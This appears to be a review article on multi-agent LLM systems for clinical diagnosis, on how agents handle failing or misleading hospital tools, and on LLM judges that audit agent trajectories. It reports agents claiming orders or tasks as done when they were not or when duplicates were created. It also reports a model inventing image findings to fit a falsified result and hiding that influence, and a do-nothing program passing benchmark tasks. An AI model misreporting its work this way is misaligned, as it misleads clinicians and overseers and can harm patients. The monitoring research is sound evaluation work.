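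To validate the auditor, the researchers took 20 steps that it had flagged and 20 that it had passed for each type of failure. Three clinical experts judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and the majority decided whether it was a failure. The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags, about a quarter, as false alarms, but found only six failures among the 200 steps that the auditor had passed. For unsupported observations and unused specialist knowledge, the published scores imply that the experts accepted only 13 and 12 of the 20 flags, respectively, so the true rates of these two failures may be at least a third lower than the table suggests.

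The 98.42% for repetition also sounds worse than it is, because a single repetition anywhere in a discussion was enough to count, and three agents that have already agreed on the right answer may have nothing useful to add. Still, the auditor flagged 86.89% of the steps it checked for repetition, so agents rarely checked the evidence afresh when they looked at a case again. Zhu and colleagues are right to warn doctors against treating repeated agreement as a second opinion.

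Review did sometimes correct a wrong answer. One question was whether it is harder to put a breathing tube into a patient's airway in a helicopter. An agent first answered no, because the difference in success rates wasn't statistically significant. On review, it noted that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two tubes that had gone into the oesophagus, and changed to the correct answer.

### How a misreading becomes a consensus

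Another question was whether an image showed the petrous part of the temporal bone, the dense part of the skull around the inner ear. In the first round, an agent chose the correct option but mistook a white rectangular specimen label for a surgical clamp. It therefore described the image as an operation, although it showed a post-mortem specimen. In the later discussion, the team didn't correct this mistake but built on it, and unanimously agreed on the wrong option.

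The first agent's initial answer was correct, so a test of its accuracy would have found no error. Zhu and colleagues recommend correcting such a misreading and rerunning the case, because further discussion would start from the same false fact.

Sometimes every agent starts with the same error. In one case, a baby was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures and jaundice after moving on to baby foods. Agents labelled as specialists in paediatrics, genetics and neonatology all diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar that comes from the lactose in milk. They reasoned that baby foods introduce lactose, but the baby had tolerated feeding from birth. The correct diagnosis was hereditary fructose intolerance. The coordinating agent cited the agreement of "all three specialists", although all three were copies of one small model.

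The auditor classed this as authority bias, which became more common in later rounds. It affected 35.30% of the coordinating agents' 4,802 first-round summaries, 63.23% of the 310 in the second round and 68.75% of the 96 in the third. Most teams had finished by the second round, so the later figures probably come from harder cases. They suggest that coordinating agents often fail to check the evidence in the cases that most need it, but they don't show that another round makes a team more deferential.

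The 5.11% rate for suppressed minorities is low partly because it includes the many cases where no agent disagreed. In the second and third rounds, 17% to 19% of summaries and decisions overrode a correct minority. In one first-round example, an agent labelled a radiologist noticed that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged. The coordinating agent acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, then sided with the cardiologist and internist agents because they had two votes.

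The failure rates depend heavily on the model. When agents first read an image, the auditor flagged unsupported observations in 40.2% of readings by Qwen-3VL, a small open model, and 3.6% of those by Gemini-3-Flash. The auditor also ran on Gemini-3-Flash, so it may have misread some images the same way and missed those errors.

All the tasks were questions with fixed options. The agents couldn't examine live patients or order tests, and Zhu and colleagues warn that tool-using systems may fail in other ways. Their results show how copies of a model discuss a question, but we can't use them to estimate how often a system like MAI-DxO would harm a patient.

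### Teams that beat their members

Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) found much larger benefits in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*. They formed three councils, each with four models from different companies, and gave them 100 written cases of eye disease. Each council's models answered separately, then reviewed and ranked all the answers without knowing which model had written which. One model, the chair, used the answers and reviews to write a final response.

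| Council | Correct: average member | Correct: council | Harmful: average member | Harmful: council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Fast, cheaper models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

An LLM judge scored the answers. A second judge confirmed every improvement but found that harm from the open models fell by 9 percentage points, compared with the first judge's 16.5.

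The comparison is between the council and its average member, but a hospital choosing a single model would pick the best one. GPT-5.2, a member of the fast council, gave harmful answers in 9% of cases on its own, while the council did so in 16%. The researchers suspect that weaker members dilute a strong model's answers.

They also worry that consensus leaves out findings that only one agent mentions, because omissions accounted for 60.4% of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 44.5% of the individual models'. But the councils gave far fewer harmful answers in total, so harmful omissions occurred in about 10% of their answers, compared with about 14% of the individual models'.

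All three councils mixed models from different companies, so the study can't show how much the variety mattered. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing a team of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with teams made up of three copies of one of those models. All the agents had the same instructions, and o4-mini supervised every team in the main tests.

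On 498 rare-disease cases, the mixed team ranked the right disease first 39.3% of the time (Recall@1), compared with 37.6% for Gemini alone, the best single model. That is a difference of fewer than ten patients. The team had a clearer advantage in listing the right disease among its top ten suggestions (Recall@10), at 61.4% against 57.1% for the next best system. Mixing models seems to help more with getting the right disease onto the list than with moving it to the top. A team made of copies of one model could even do worse than that model alone. On the HMS cases from a German clinic, Gemini alone included the right disease in its ten suggestions for 62 of 88 patients, but a team of three Geminis did so for only 52.

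The supervisor complicates these comparisons. On 165 difficult published cases, Gemini alone was right 20.0% of the time and a team of three Geminis 33.9%. Much of that gain may come from the supervisor, o4-mini, which wrote the team's final list and scored 32.1% on its own. The mixed team got only one more case right than three copies of o4-mini. A smaller test on 40 patients gives better evidence that mixing models helps. The researchers also used Gemini and Claude as supervisors in that test, and the mixed team came first under all three supervisors, by two to six patients.

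Mixing different models can also lead a team to drop a correct answer. One HMS patient had kidney damage, stretch marks and high blood fats, caused by a disease that scars the kidney's filters. In the mixed team, o4-mini ranked this disease first. Gemini then ranked it sixth and Claude left it out, since both favoured hormonal or metabolic explanations. On its next turn, o4-mini dropped it too. A team of three o4-mini copies ranked it first throughout. Yuan and colleagues suggest warning doctors when agents disagree strongly, which would have helped here.

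The researchers present another case as a success, but its transcript contains the same kind of error as the one about the surgical clamp. The agents learned that a patient had a small jaw, a cleft palate and an "abnormal thorax morphology". Gemini suggested a rare syndrome and said it typically causes gaps in the back of the ribs. In the next round, Gemini treated those gaps as a finding in this patient, and Claude called them "game-changing". The supervisor then announced a unanimous diagnosis based on them, although the case details in the published transcript did not include them. The diagnosis was correct and already ranked first, so the invented finding did not change the result, but it gave the agents a false reason to be certain.

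### Does it help to order an agent to disagree?

One possible remedy for agents that agree too easily is to make one of them object. Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, tried this on 302 rare-disease cases, using GPT-5.1 for every agent. In the adversarial team, one agent proposed a diagnosis, a critic looked for evidence against it, the first agent replied, and a judge decided. This team scored 27.3%, compared with 48.5% for GPT-5.1 alone.

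Almasoud's critic had to find contradictory evidence however strong the diagnosis was, so it often raised plausible but irrelevant objections to correct answers. When the critic named the right disease, the first agent often persuaded the judge to reject it. The right disease came up in 44.0% of the discussions. MAI-DxO's Dr. Challenger also looks for contrary evidence, but unlike Almasoud's critic, which could only argue, it can propose a test to settle the question.

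Two gentler designs scored slightly higher than the single model. A hierarchy in which senior agents narrowed down a junior's list reached 50.0%, and a panel of three specialists with a chairman reached 49.8%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.1 also did the scoring, with half marks for near misses. Almasoud reports that the researchers who collected these cases found a clear benefit from discussion, but they used older models, which may have had more to gain.

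### When is a team worth its cost?

| Study | Model calls per case | Compared with one model |
|---|---|---|
| Misaghi and colleagues | 9 | 4 to 10 points above the average member |
| Yuan and colleagues, rare diseases | up to 13 turns | 1.7 points above the best member |
| Almasoud, hierarchy | 3 | 1.5 points higher |
| Almasoud, specialist panel | 4 | 1.3 points higher |
| Almasoud, forced debate | 4 | 21.2 points lower |

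*Differences in accuracy, Recall@1 or Almasoud's diagnostic score.*

The calls in a team also tend to be longer, because agents read one another's answers. Mixing models from different companies doesn't necessarily raise the cost, since Yuan and colleagues found that teams of three Geminis or three Claudes sometimes cost more than the mixed team. They still consider any long discussion a serious obstacle in emergency triage, where minutes matter.

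Weaker models generally have more to gain from working in teams. In MedAgentAudit, GPT-5.2 alone answered 461 of 600 questions correctly, and all six of its teams did worse, with 439 to 458 correct. The small Qwen models answered 379 correctly alone, and four of their six teams beat that, the best with 400. A hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers could therefore benefit from a team, while one with access to a leading model may do better using it alone.

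Even when a team of agents outperforms a single model, their discussion may not be the reason. *AI Consilium* argues that using a team changes several things at once, and it calls for comparisons that give the single model the same amount of computation. For example, a council that makes nine model calls could be compared with the most common of nine answers from one model. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to this than most studies. On three diagnostic datasets, its team outperformed several single-agent methods, including one that combined three lines of reasoning from the same model.

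A team of agents is probably most useful when its members have separate evidence. If one agent reads the scan and another reads the notes, each can catch something the other couldn't have known. The teams in MedAgentAudit all discussed a single shared input, and none of these studies isolates the effect of dividing the input among agents. A review cited in *MDIA* (2026) offers indirect support. In that review, single agents with tools beat their underlying models by a median of 53 percentage points. Those studies covered varied tasks, but the gain is far larger than any benefit from discussion in the table above. A hospital with a limited budget would probably benefit more from giving one agent access to the original scan or a missing test result than from adding two more agents to discuss the same summary.

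## What happens when a tool fails or returns the wrong data?

Hospital software that an agent queries can time out, return last week's result or return another patient's, and an agent that can place orders may then act on the mistake. The accuracy tests of DeepRare, MAI-DxO and MIRA did not examine such failures, so the evidence comes from studies in which researchers break the tools on purpose or check what agents did to a record.

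### When an order only looks complete

Many of these studies use the simulated EHR from *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), which holds the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients on a FHIR server. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks for it, such as finding a recent magnesium result, recording a blood pressure or ordering a referral. In one type of task, the agent looks up a patient's potassium level and, if it is low, orders a replacement dose based on the hospital's instructions. The best of the 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of the tasks. Only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order, according to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a study of AI graders.

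Jiang and colleagues let agents read the record but not change it, because the server takes about 90 seconds to start and they didn't want to reset it after every task. When an agent sends an order, the software checks only that the message has a readable format and then reports success, although the order never reaches the record. A grader later compares the contents of the order with a set of rules.

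A benchmark can show that an agent wrote a suitable order, but a working record system might still refuse it. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent one referral to two addresses that agents had used on the benchmark's own server. The server created the referral at one address and returned an error at the other. In the benchmark, the agent gets the same success message whichever address it uses. No run that used the wrong address passed, so this didn't inflate the scores, but the agents had no chance to notice the error and try again.

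An agent can also score well by doing nothing. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program that finishes immediately, without opening the record, passed 41.7% of 600 tasks from MedAgentBench and its successor, because many of the patients needed no action. On a corrected set of 508 tasks, doing nothing scores 8.9% and GPT-5.5 scores 78.7%. GPT-5.5 was right on 93.3% of the tasks where the patient needed no action and 77.3% of those where the patient did. Part of that difference comes from tasks that require an exact drug or procedure code, which the agent has little way to work out.

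*PhysicianBench* carries out each order and then checks the record for it. When GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 failed to act correctly on this benchmark, it had usually described the right action in its note but never created the order. If the order was for a drug, a doctor who read the note would think the patient was getting it.

Small models often make the same mistake. Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, had models process invoices with three tools, one to read documents and two to query and update a database. The success rates for one family of models were:

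| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 95.1% |

The researchers read 200 failures, and in about 68% of them the model wrote a plausible answer without ever calling the tool. In the rest, it tried to call the tool but got the name or format wrong. These are older models and the task isn't medical, but a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers should test for these failures first. The largest model did slightly worse than the one half its size, so a larger model won't necessarily use tools better.

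### Breaking the tools on purpose

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, turned MedAgentBench into a test of how agents recover from faults. In their version, the server carries out the agent's orders. MedToolFault is the test, and it inserts six classes of fault:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Interface drift | The software now expects the patient's number under "subject" and rejects requests that put it under "patient" |
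| Temporary failure | A search returns an error but would work on a second attempt |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | The agent asks for the latest potassium result and gets an older one |
| Patient mismatch | The results belong to somebody else |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result disagrees with the final one |
| Uncertain order | The agent places an order and gets no confirmation |

A run counts as a safe success only if the agent's answer is correct, the record contains every change the task required, and the record contains no forbidden change, such as a duplicate order or an entry in the wrong patient's file. An agent that reports the right potassium level but never orders the required replacement fails the second requirement, and one that orders it twice fails the third. Zhan and colleagues call a forbidden change an unsafe state, and they report unsafe states separately because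 an agent can avoid them all by never ordering anything.

### The lost reply

The hardest fault to handle is when the agent can't tell whether an order went through. Suppose a patient's potassium is 3.1, and the hospital's instructions are to give 10 units for every 0.1 below 3.5. The agent correctly calculates a dose of 40 units and sends the order, but the connection times out before a reply arrives.

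The agent sees the same error message whether the order never reached the server or the server carried it out and the reply got lost. If the agent resends an order that went through, the record will contain 80 units, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. If it doesn't resend an order that never arrived, the patient gets no potassium.

A third possibility is that the order is still on its way. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, include this case in a test of how agents handle timeouts in software tasks. The number of potassium orders that end up in the record depends on what the agent does next:

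| What happened to the first order | Send again | Don't send again | Check the record, then send again if it's missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It went through, but the reply got lost | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It is still on its way | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Checking first is clearly the best of the three, but it fails if the order arrives after the check.

### What a checking layer fixes

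MedGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, does this checking automatically. Before the agent places an order, MedGuard lists any equivalent orders already in the record. If the reply gets lost, it lists them again. If there is one new order, the first attempt worked, so MedGuard doesn't repeat it. If there is no new order, it tries once more. If there are several, or the check itself fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved. When the agent is only reading data, MedGuard fetches the official result again and confirms that it is final and belongs to the right patient. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that a similar check before retrying reduced duplicates in every non-medical setting it tested.

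Zhan and colleagues ran eight models on 255 tasks, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Even on tasks that a model could solve when nothing went wrong, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the fault tests. MedGuard raised safe success on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. The results for five of the models, counting all tasks, were:

| Model | Safe success, no faults | Safe success, faults | Safe success, faults and MedGuard | Unsafe states, faults | Unsafe states, faults and MedGuard |
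|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |

*Unsafe states are out of 202 fault tests in which the task required a change to the record.*

MedGuard made every model more successful, but it also led to more unsafe states with Phi and Llama, the two weakest models here. This may be because MedGuard helps agents past errors that would otherwise have stopped them, and they then make other mistakes, such as placing a wrong order. MedGuard can confirm that an order went through, but it can't check whether the dose is right.

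Automatic retries after a timeout are risky because the order may already have gone through. In 60 tests where the order went through and only the reply was lost, Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning created five duplicate orders when it handled the timeout itself. There were 51 duplicates when ordinary software retried for it, and none with MedGuard.

Giving the agents better instructions worked less well than MedGuard. In a follow-up, some agents received a checklist for verifying the patient, the evidence and the outcome of each order. Ministral's success rate rose from 49.0% to 59.9%, but Qwen3.5's fell slightly, from 53.8% to 51.2%. With MedGuard, Ministral reached 79.4% and Qwen3.5 reached 71.8%.

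MedGuard failed when a new order took a moment to appear in the record. It checked too early, found nothing, and therefore sent the order again. All four models in this test scored 0 out of 60. MedGuard also did badly when another user was adding similar orders at the same time, which is normal in a hospital. The largest model in the study, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded in 60 of 120 such tests with MedGuard, compared with three without it.

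In another follow-up, MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5's unsafe states from 12 to 0 out of 435, but the agent's successful runs also fell from 481 to 297 out of 732, a drop that counting only unsafe states would miss. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, so the agent kept repeating invalid requests and often never placed the order.

### Do the leading models recover better?

Zhan and colleagues tested only small, open-weight models, with at most 20 billion parameters. The best evidence on stronger models comes from outside medicine. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks such as charging customers and sending emails.

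When a reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked whether the action had gone through before repeating it, and they created duplicates in only 0.5% of runs. The two weaker models in the main comparison created duplicates in 18% of runs. A leading model would therefore probably do much better than the small models on MedToolFault's standard timeout.

When the first request was still on its way, however, the six strongest models created duplicates in 56% of runs, because they ran the same check, found nothing and sent the request again. GPT-6 Astra did so in 25% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. Li also proves mathematically that no amount of checking can solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so its final message would not have prompted anyone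 to look for the duplicate.

Agents created duplicates in 13% of runs when the service gave them no way to check, compared with about 30% when it did. Without a check, most agents asked a human, who could see what had happened. A check that can miss a late request may be worse than none, because agents rely on it.

The most effective remedy was to change the service. The agent attaches a unique key to each request, and the service carries out a request with a given key only once. When every service accepted keys, the overall share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. The potassium order would then result in one dose in all three rows of the table above. This works only if the agent reuses the right key. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 runs when the prompt also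 contained an invalid key labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such mistakes.

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) inserted a wider range of faults than timeouts into general tasks, keeping every task solvable. The best of the 12 models they tested solved 51% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 45% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41%. GPT-5.4 solved 73% of the tasks in which a result arrived in an odd format, but only 28% of those in which part of its request was lost or altered on the way to the tool. In a hospital, a lost or altered request could make a search run without its date limit and return an old result that looks current. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

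### When the tool returns a false finding

A timeout produces an error message, but a false result can look exactly like a true one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four Claude models on yes-or-no questions about 20 radiology images. After a model had answered, an image-analysis tool gave it the opposite of the true finding, and the model answered again.

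Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up 15 of its 18 correct answers, while Claude Opus 5 gave up only one of 13. But Opus 5 answered the same way in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, which suggests that it mostly ignored the tool. Ignoring the tool protects it from bad data but also means it gains little when the tool works.

When the same false finding was attributed to a radiologist in the conversation, Opus 5 gave up 10 of its 13 correct answers. The researchers can't tell whether the attribution made the difference or whether Opus 5 gave more weight to text in the conversation than to tool output. Its explanations hid the influence of the false finding. On one image, Opus 5 first described a normal diaphragm. After reading the false finding, it reported that the normal shape was gone, as if it could see this in the image. A doctor who read only the second explanation would have no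 reason to suspect an error. The study is far too small for its percentages to mean much.

A tool can also return genuine results for the wrong patient. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* describes a test in which six models copied diagnosis codes from emergency visits into patient records. Each batch contained ten visits by the same patient, and the researchers altered one visit by swapping its header for another patient's, changing one digit of the record number, or changing the age. An agent that was unsure could enter "UNKNOWN".

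GPT-4.1 flagged a mismatch in 17.4% of runs with a swapped header and never flagged the smaller changes. GPT-4.1-nano flagged 4.4% of the swapped headers. GPT-5-chat never flagged a mismatch, though it left out some responses in 12.6% of cases. The other models rarely left out responses.

The agents' task was to copy codes, so the test measures whether they notice a mismatch while doing something else. They might do better if told to check, and the models are old by now. But a hospital doesn't need a language model for this, because ordinary software can compare two record numbers before it saves anything and would catch both the swapped header and the changed digit every time.

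### Same patient, different orders

Even when every tool works, an agent may act differently when it repeats a task, and an average success rate doesn't show this. For example, two agents could each succeed in 90% of runs on the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten, while Agent B has an independent 90% chance of solving any task on each run.

| Runs in a row | Tasks that A solves every time | Tasks that B solves every time |
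|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 = 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59% |

A hospital could find the ten tasks that Agent A can't do and leave them to humans, but it couldn't do this with Agent B because Agent B might fail on any patient.

Real agents fall between the two. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks in an average run but only 28% in all three runs. If it behaved like Agent B, it would have completed about 10% in all three, so some tasks are reliably within its ability. It completed about 57% at least once, which leaves nearly three tasks in ten that it solved in some runs but not others. For those tasks, a single test run would be a poor guide to how it would handle the next patient.

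Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with two small models, keeping every input the same, and compared the orders the models placed. At a setting that allows some randomness in word choice, Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28, the orders it placed differed in a code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose. With less randomness, the orders differed in 11 of 21 tasks, and none of the differences affected the clinical content.

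For 22 of those 43 tasks, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures, although the agent's orders differed between runs. The study found no task that a model passed every time while changing its orders, so it shows that weak agents fail inconsistently. It is not yet known whether strong agents also vary their orders when they succeed, because PhysicianBench reports only whether each run passed.

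Jiang and colleagues scored a single attempt per task because one wrong action can have serious consequences in medicine. Bellibatlu and colleagues answer that the same risk is a reason to repeat the test, since one attempt can't show whether the agent will repeat a wrong action.

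## Can a second AI model be trusted to find the errors?

Running every test five times also means checking five times as many trajectories, and few doctors have time to read them. *MedAgentAudit* had 14,400 discussions to check, so it used an AI auditor. LLM judges like this are cheap and fast. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of having a clinician rate one answer at $9.17, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive of its five LLM judges. In a study that the review *Artificial Authority* describes, physicians took about ten minutes to score a summary of a patient's records, and an LLM judge took 22 seconds.

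*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies of language models used to judge AI output. In 37 of them, the judge scored or compared systems, as in a benchmark. In three, its scores helped train another model, and in nine, it checked other agents' work in a multi-agent system. If a judge overlooked skipped laboratory checks, agents that skip them would score too well on a benchmark. In training, the same error could teach agents to skip the checks, and in a hospital, the judge would fail to stop an order placed without them. Only 13 of the 49 studies tested their judge for any kind of bias, and 13 involved no human experts.

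### Planting one error at a time

Real trajectories have no list of their errors, so it is hard to know what a judge has missed. Neda Ghafouri avoided this problem in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026) by planting the errors.

Two agents attempted 315 tasks in MedAgentBench's simulated EHR. Ghafouri kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter checker, an ordinary rule-based program. It checks that the agent used the right patient's file, looked up the necessary laboratory result before ordering, got the dose right, reported values that match the record, and sent every order it claimed to have sent. Few agent runs on drug orders were suitable, so most of the correct trajectories for those tasks came from a script. The final set contained 193 verified trajectories.

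Ghafouri then made 416 copies, each with one planted error, which might be a potassium dose ten times too high or the omission of a laboratory lookup that should come before the order. Six open-weight models judged the originals and the copies separately. They saw the task and the agent's final answer, and in some conditions also its tool calls, its written reasoning and the EHR's responses. The experiment also varied the instructions and used 60 harmless edits as controls, producing 32,112 verdicts in total.

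### Paired discrimination

The share of errors that a judge model catches means little by itself, because a judge that flags everything catches every error. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), one model flagged 99% of the faulty runs from a simulated customer-support desk and all 100 of the correct ones.

Ghafouri adopted Mohammadi's solution, which is to compare each faulty copy with the correct run it came from:

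```
paired discrimination = (b10 − b01) / n
```

Here b10 is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, b01 is the number in which it flags only the correct original, and n is the number of pairs. Suppose two judges each examine ten pairs:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags both | 5 | 0 |
| Flags only the faulty copy (b10) | 3 | 6 |
| Flags only the correct original (b01) | 1 | 0 |
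| Flags neither | 1 | 4 |
| Errors caught | 8/10 = 80% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Paired discrimination | (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2 | (6 − 0)/10 = 0.6 |

Judge A catches more errors, but it also flags six of the ten correct runs, so its warnings are weak evidence of an error. The score equals the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for Judge A). A judge that guesses scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

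### What the judges needed to see

The results below are for judges told to examine each step, and are split by whether an error changed the agent's final answer.

| Evidence the judge saw | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the EHR's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
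| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that were shown only the answer could not detect errors that left it unchanged, because they received the same text for the faulty run and the correct one. They still flagged more than half of the correct runs (56% when told simply to assess the task as a whole). A study of faulty runs alone would therefore have made it look as if these judges caught about half the errors.

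The judges did no better when the error changed the answer. If an agent reports a potassium level of 4.1 and the record contains 3.1, a judge that sees only the answer can't check the number. Adding the EHR's responses to the tool calls raised discrimination by 0.64 for misreported values like this.

Showing the judges the agent's own reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered their discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. The study doesn't establish why, but a false value may look more credible when the reasoning builds on it. In a review of 40 verdicts that wrongly passed a run as safe, nine of the judges' explanations included the fact that the reported value contradicted the record.

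These findings suggest that a judge should see the record but not the agent's explanation. The wording of the instructions mattered much less, changing discrimination by at most 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same.

### Rules and judges miss different errors

Ghafouri also compared the judges with the benchmark's grader and the rule-based checker. The last column shows how often most of the six judges flagged the error after seeing the full trajectory.

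| Planted error | Cases | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Order that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
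| Order claimed but never sent | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because it evaluates what the agent ordered, not how the agent decided. It does well on everything else, but it needs a reference answer, which isn't available for a new patient.

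Together, the checker and the judges caught 97% of the errors without needing the reference answers. For every error type except misreported values, at least one of them caught all the cases, so the dozen or so errors that both missed must all have been misreported values. When a doctor reads "potassium 4.1" in an agent's summary, that could be the kind of statement automatic checks are worst at verifying.

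The 97% figure probably overstates how well the checker would do in real use. Ghafouri chose the verified runs partly because they had passed the checker, so it couldn't raise a false alarm on any of them. Each error also appeared alone, in a short task, and was of a type someone had thought of in advance. None involved giving a finding the wrong weight, which was the main error in 41% of the DeepRare failures that specialists reviewed.

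Combining all six judges raised discrimination only slightly, from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained on medical material, discriminated less well than ordinary Gemma and missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

### When errors are rare, most alarms are false

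In the experiment, about two-thirds of the trajectories contained an error, but a hospital would hope for far fewer. Suppose that 1% of an agent's runs are faulty. For errors that left the answer unchanged, judges with access to the EHR's responses had a discrimination of 0.81 and flagged 7% of correct runs, so they caught about 88% of the errors. Out of 10,000 runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
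|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Correct | 693 | 9,207 | 9,900 |
| Total | 781 | 9,219 | 10,000 |

Only 88 of the 781 alarms are real, or about one in nine. If 5% of runs were faulty, about two in five alarms would be real. The best judge in the study raised fewer false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of its alarms would be right if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

Whether one real alarm in nine is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the judge selects runs for a doctor to review later, the doctor reads 781 instead of 10,000 and finds 88 of the 100 errors, which is a good use of the doctor's time. If the judge blocks orders as the agent places them, it delays 693 correct ones, some of them urgent. For half of its alarms to be real, the judge would have to flag fewer than 1% of correct runs.

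Showing that a judge is this good takes a large test. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, nearly half of its alarms would be false even if 5% of runs were faulty.

### How well judges agree with physicians

Much of what AI judges assess in medicine is less clear-cut than a planted error, so researchers compare the judges' verdicts with those of doctors. Agreement tends to be highest on narrow questions with explicit criteria. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. Li and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, but only 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Physicians agree with each other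 about as little on complex reasoning, so part of the shortfall reflects disagreement about what a good answer is.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten physicians and nine models marked short answers to exam-style questions. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model scored 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, and a typical physician scored 0.709 against the other nine. The physicians sometimes declined to judge an answer, more often on hard questions (a median of 13.7%) than on easy ones (2.7%). The two models that agreed best with the physicians never declined, so they did not indicate which verdicts needed checking.

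The Johannesburg hospital study offers the strongest evidence in favour of AI judges. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) examined the three-model jury that scored the study's diagnoses. The jury rated 4.2% of the diagnoses that specialists considered dangerous as much safer than the specialists had. New specialist panels, which re-scored only 30 diagnoses in total, did the same with 16.7% of the dangerous ones. The jury also ranked the diagnostic systems in nearly the same order as the specialists did.

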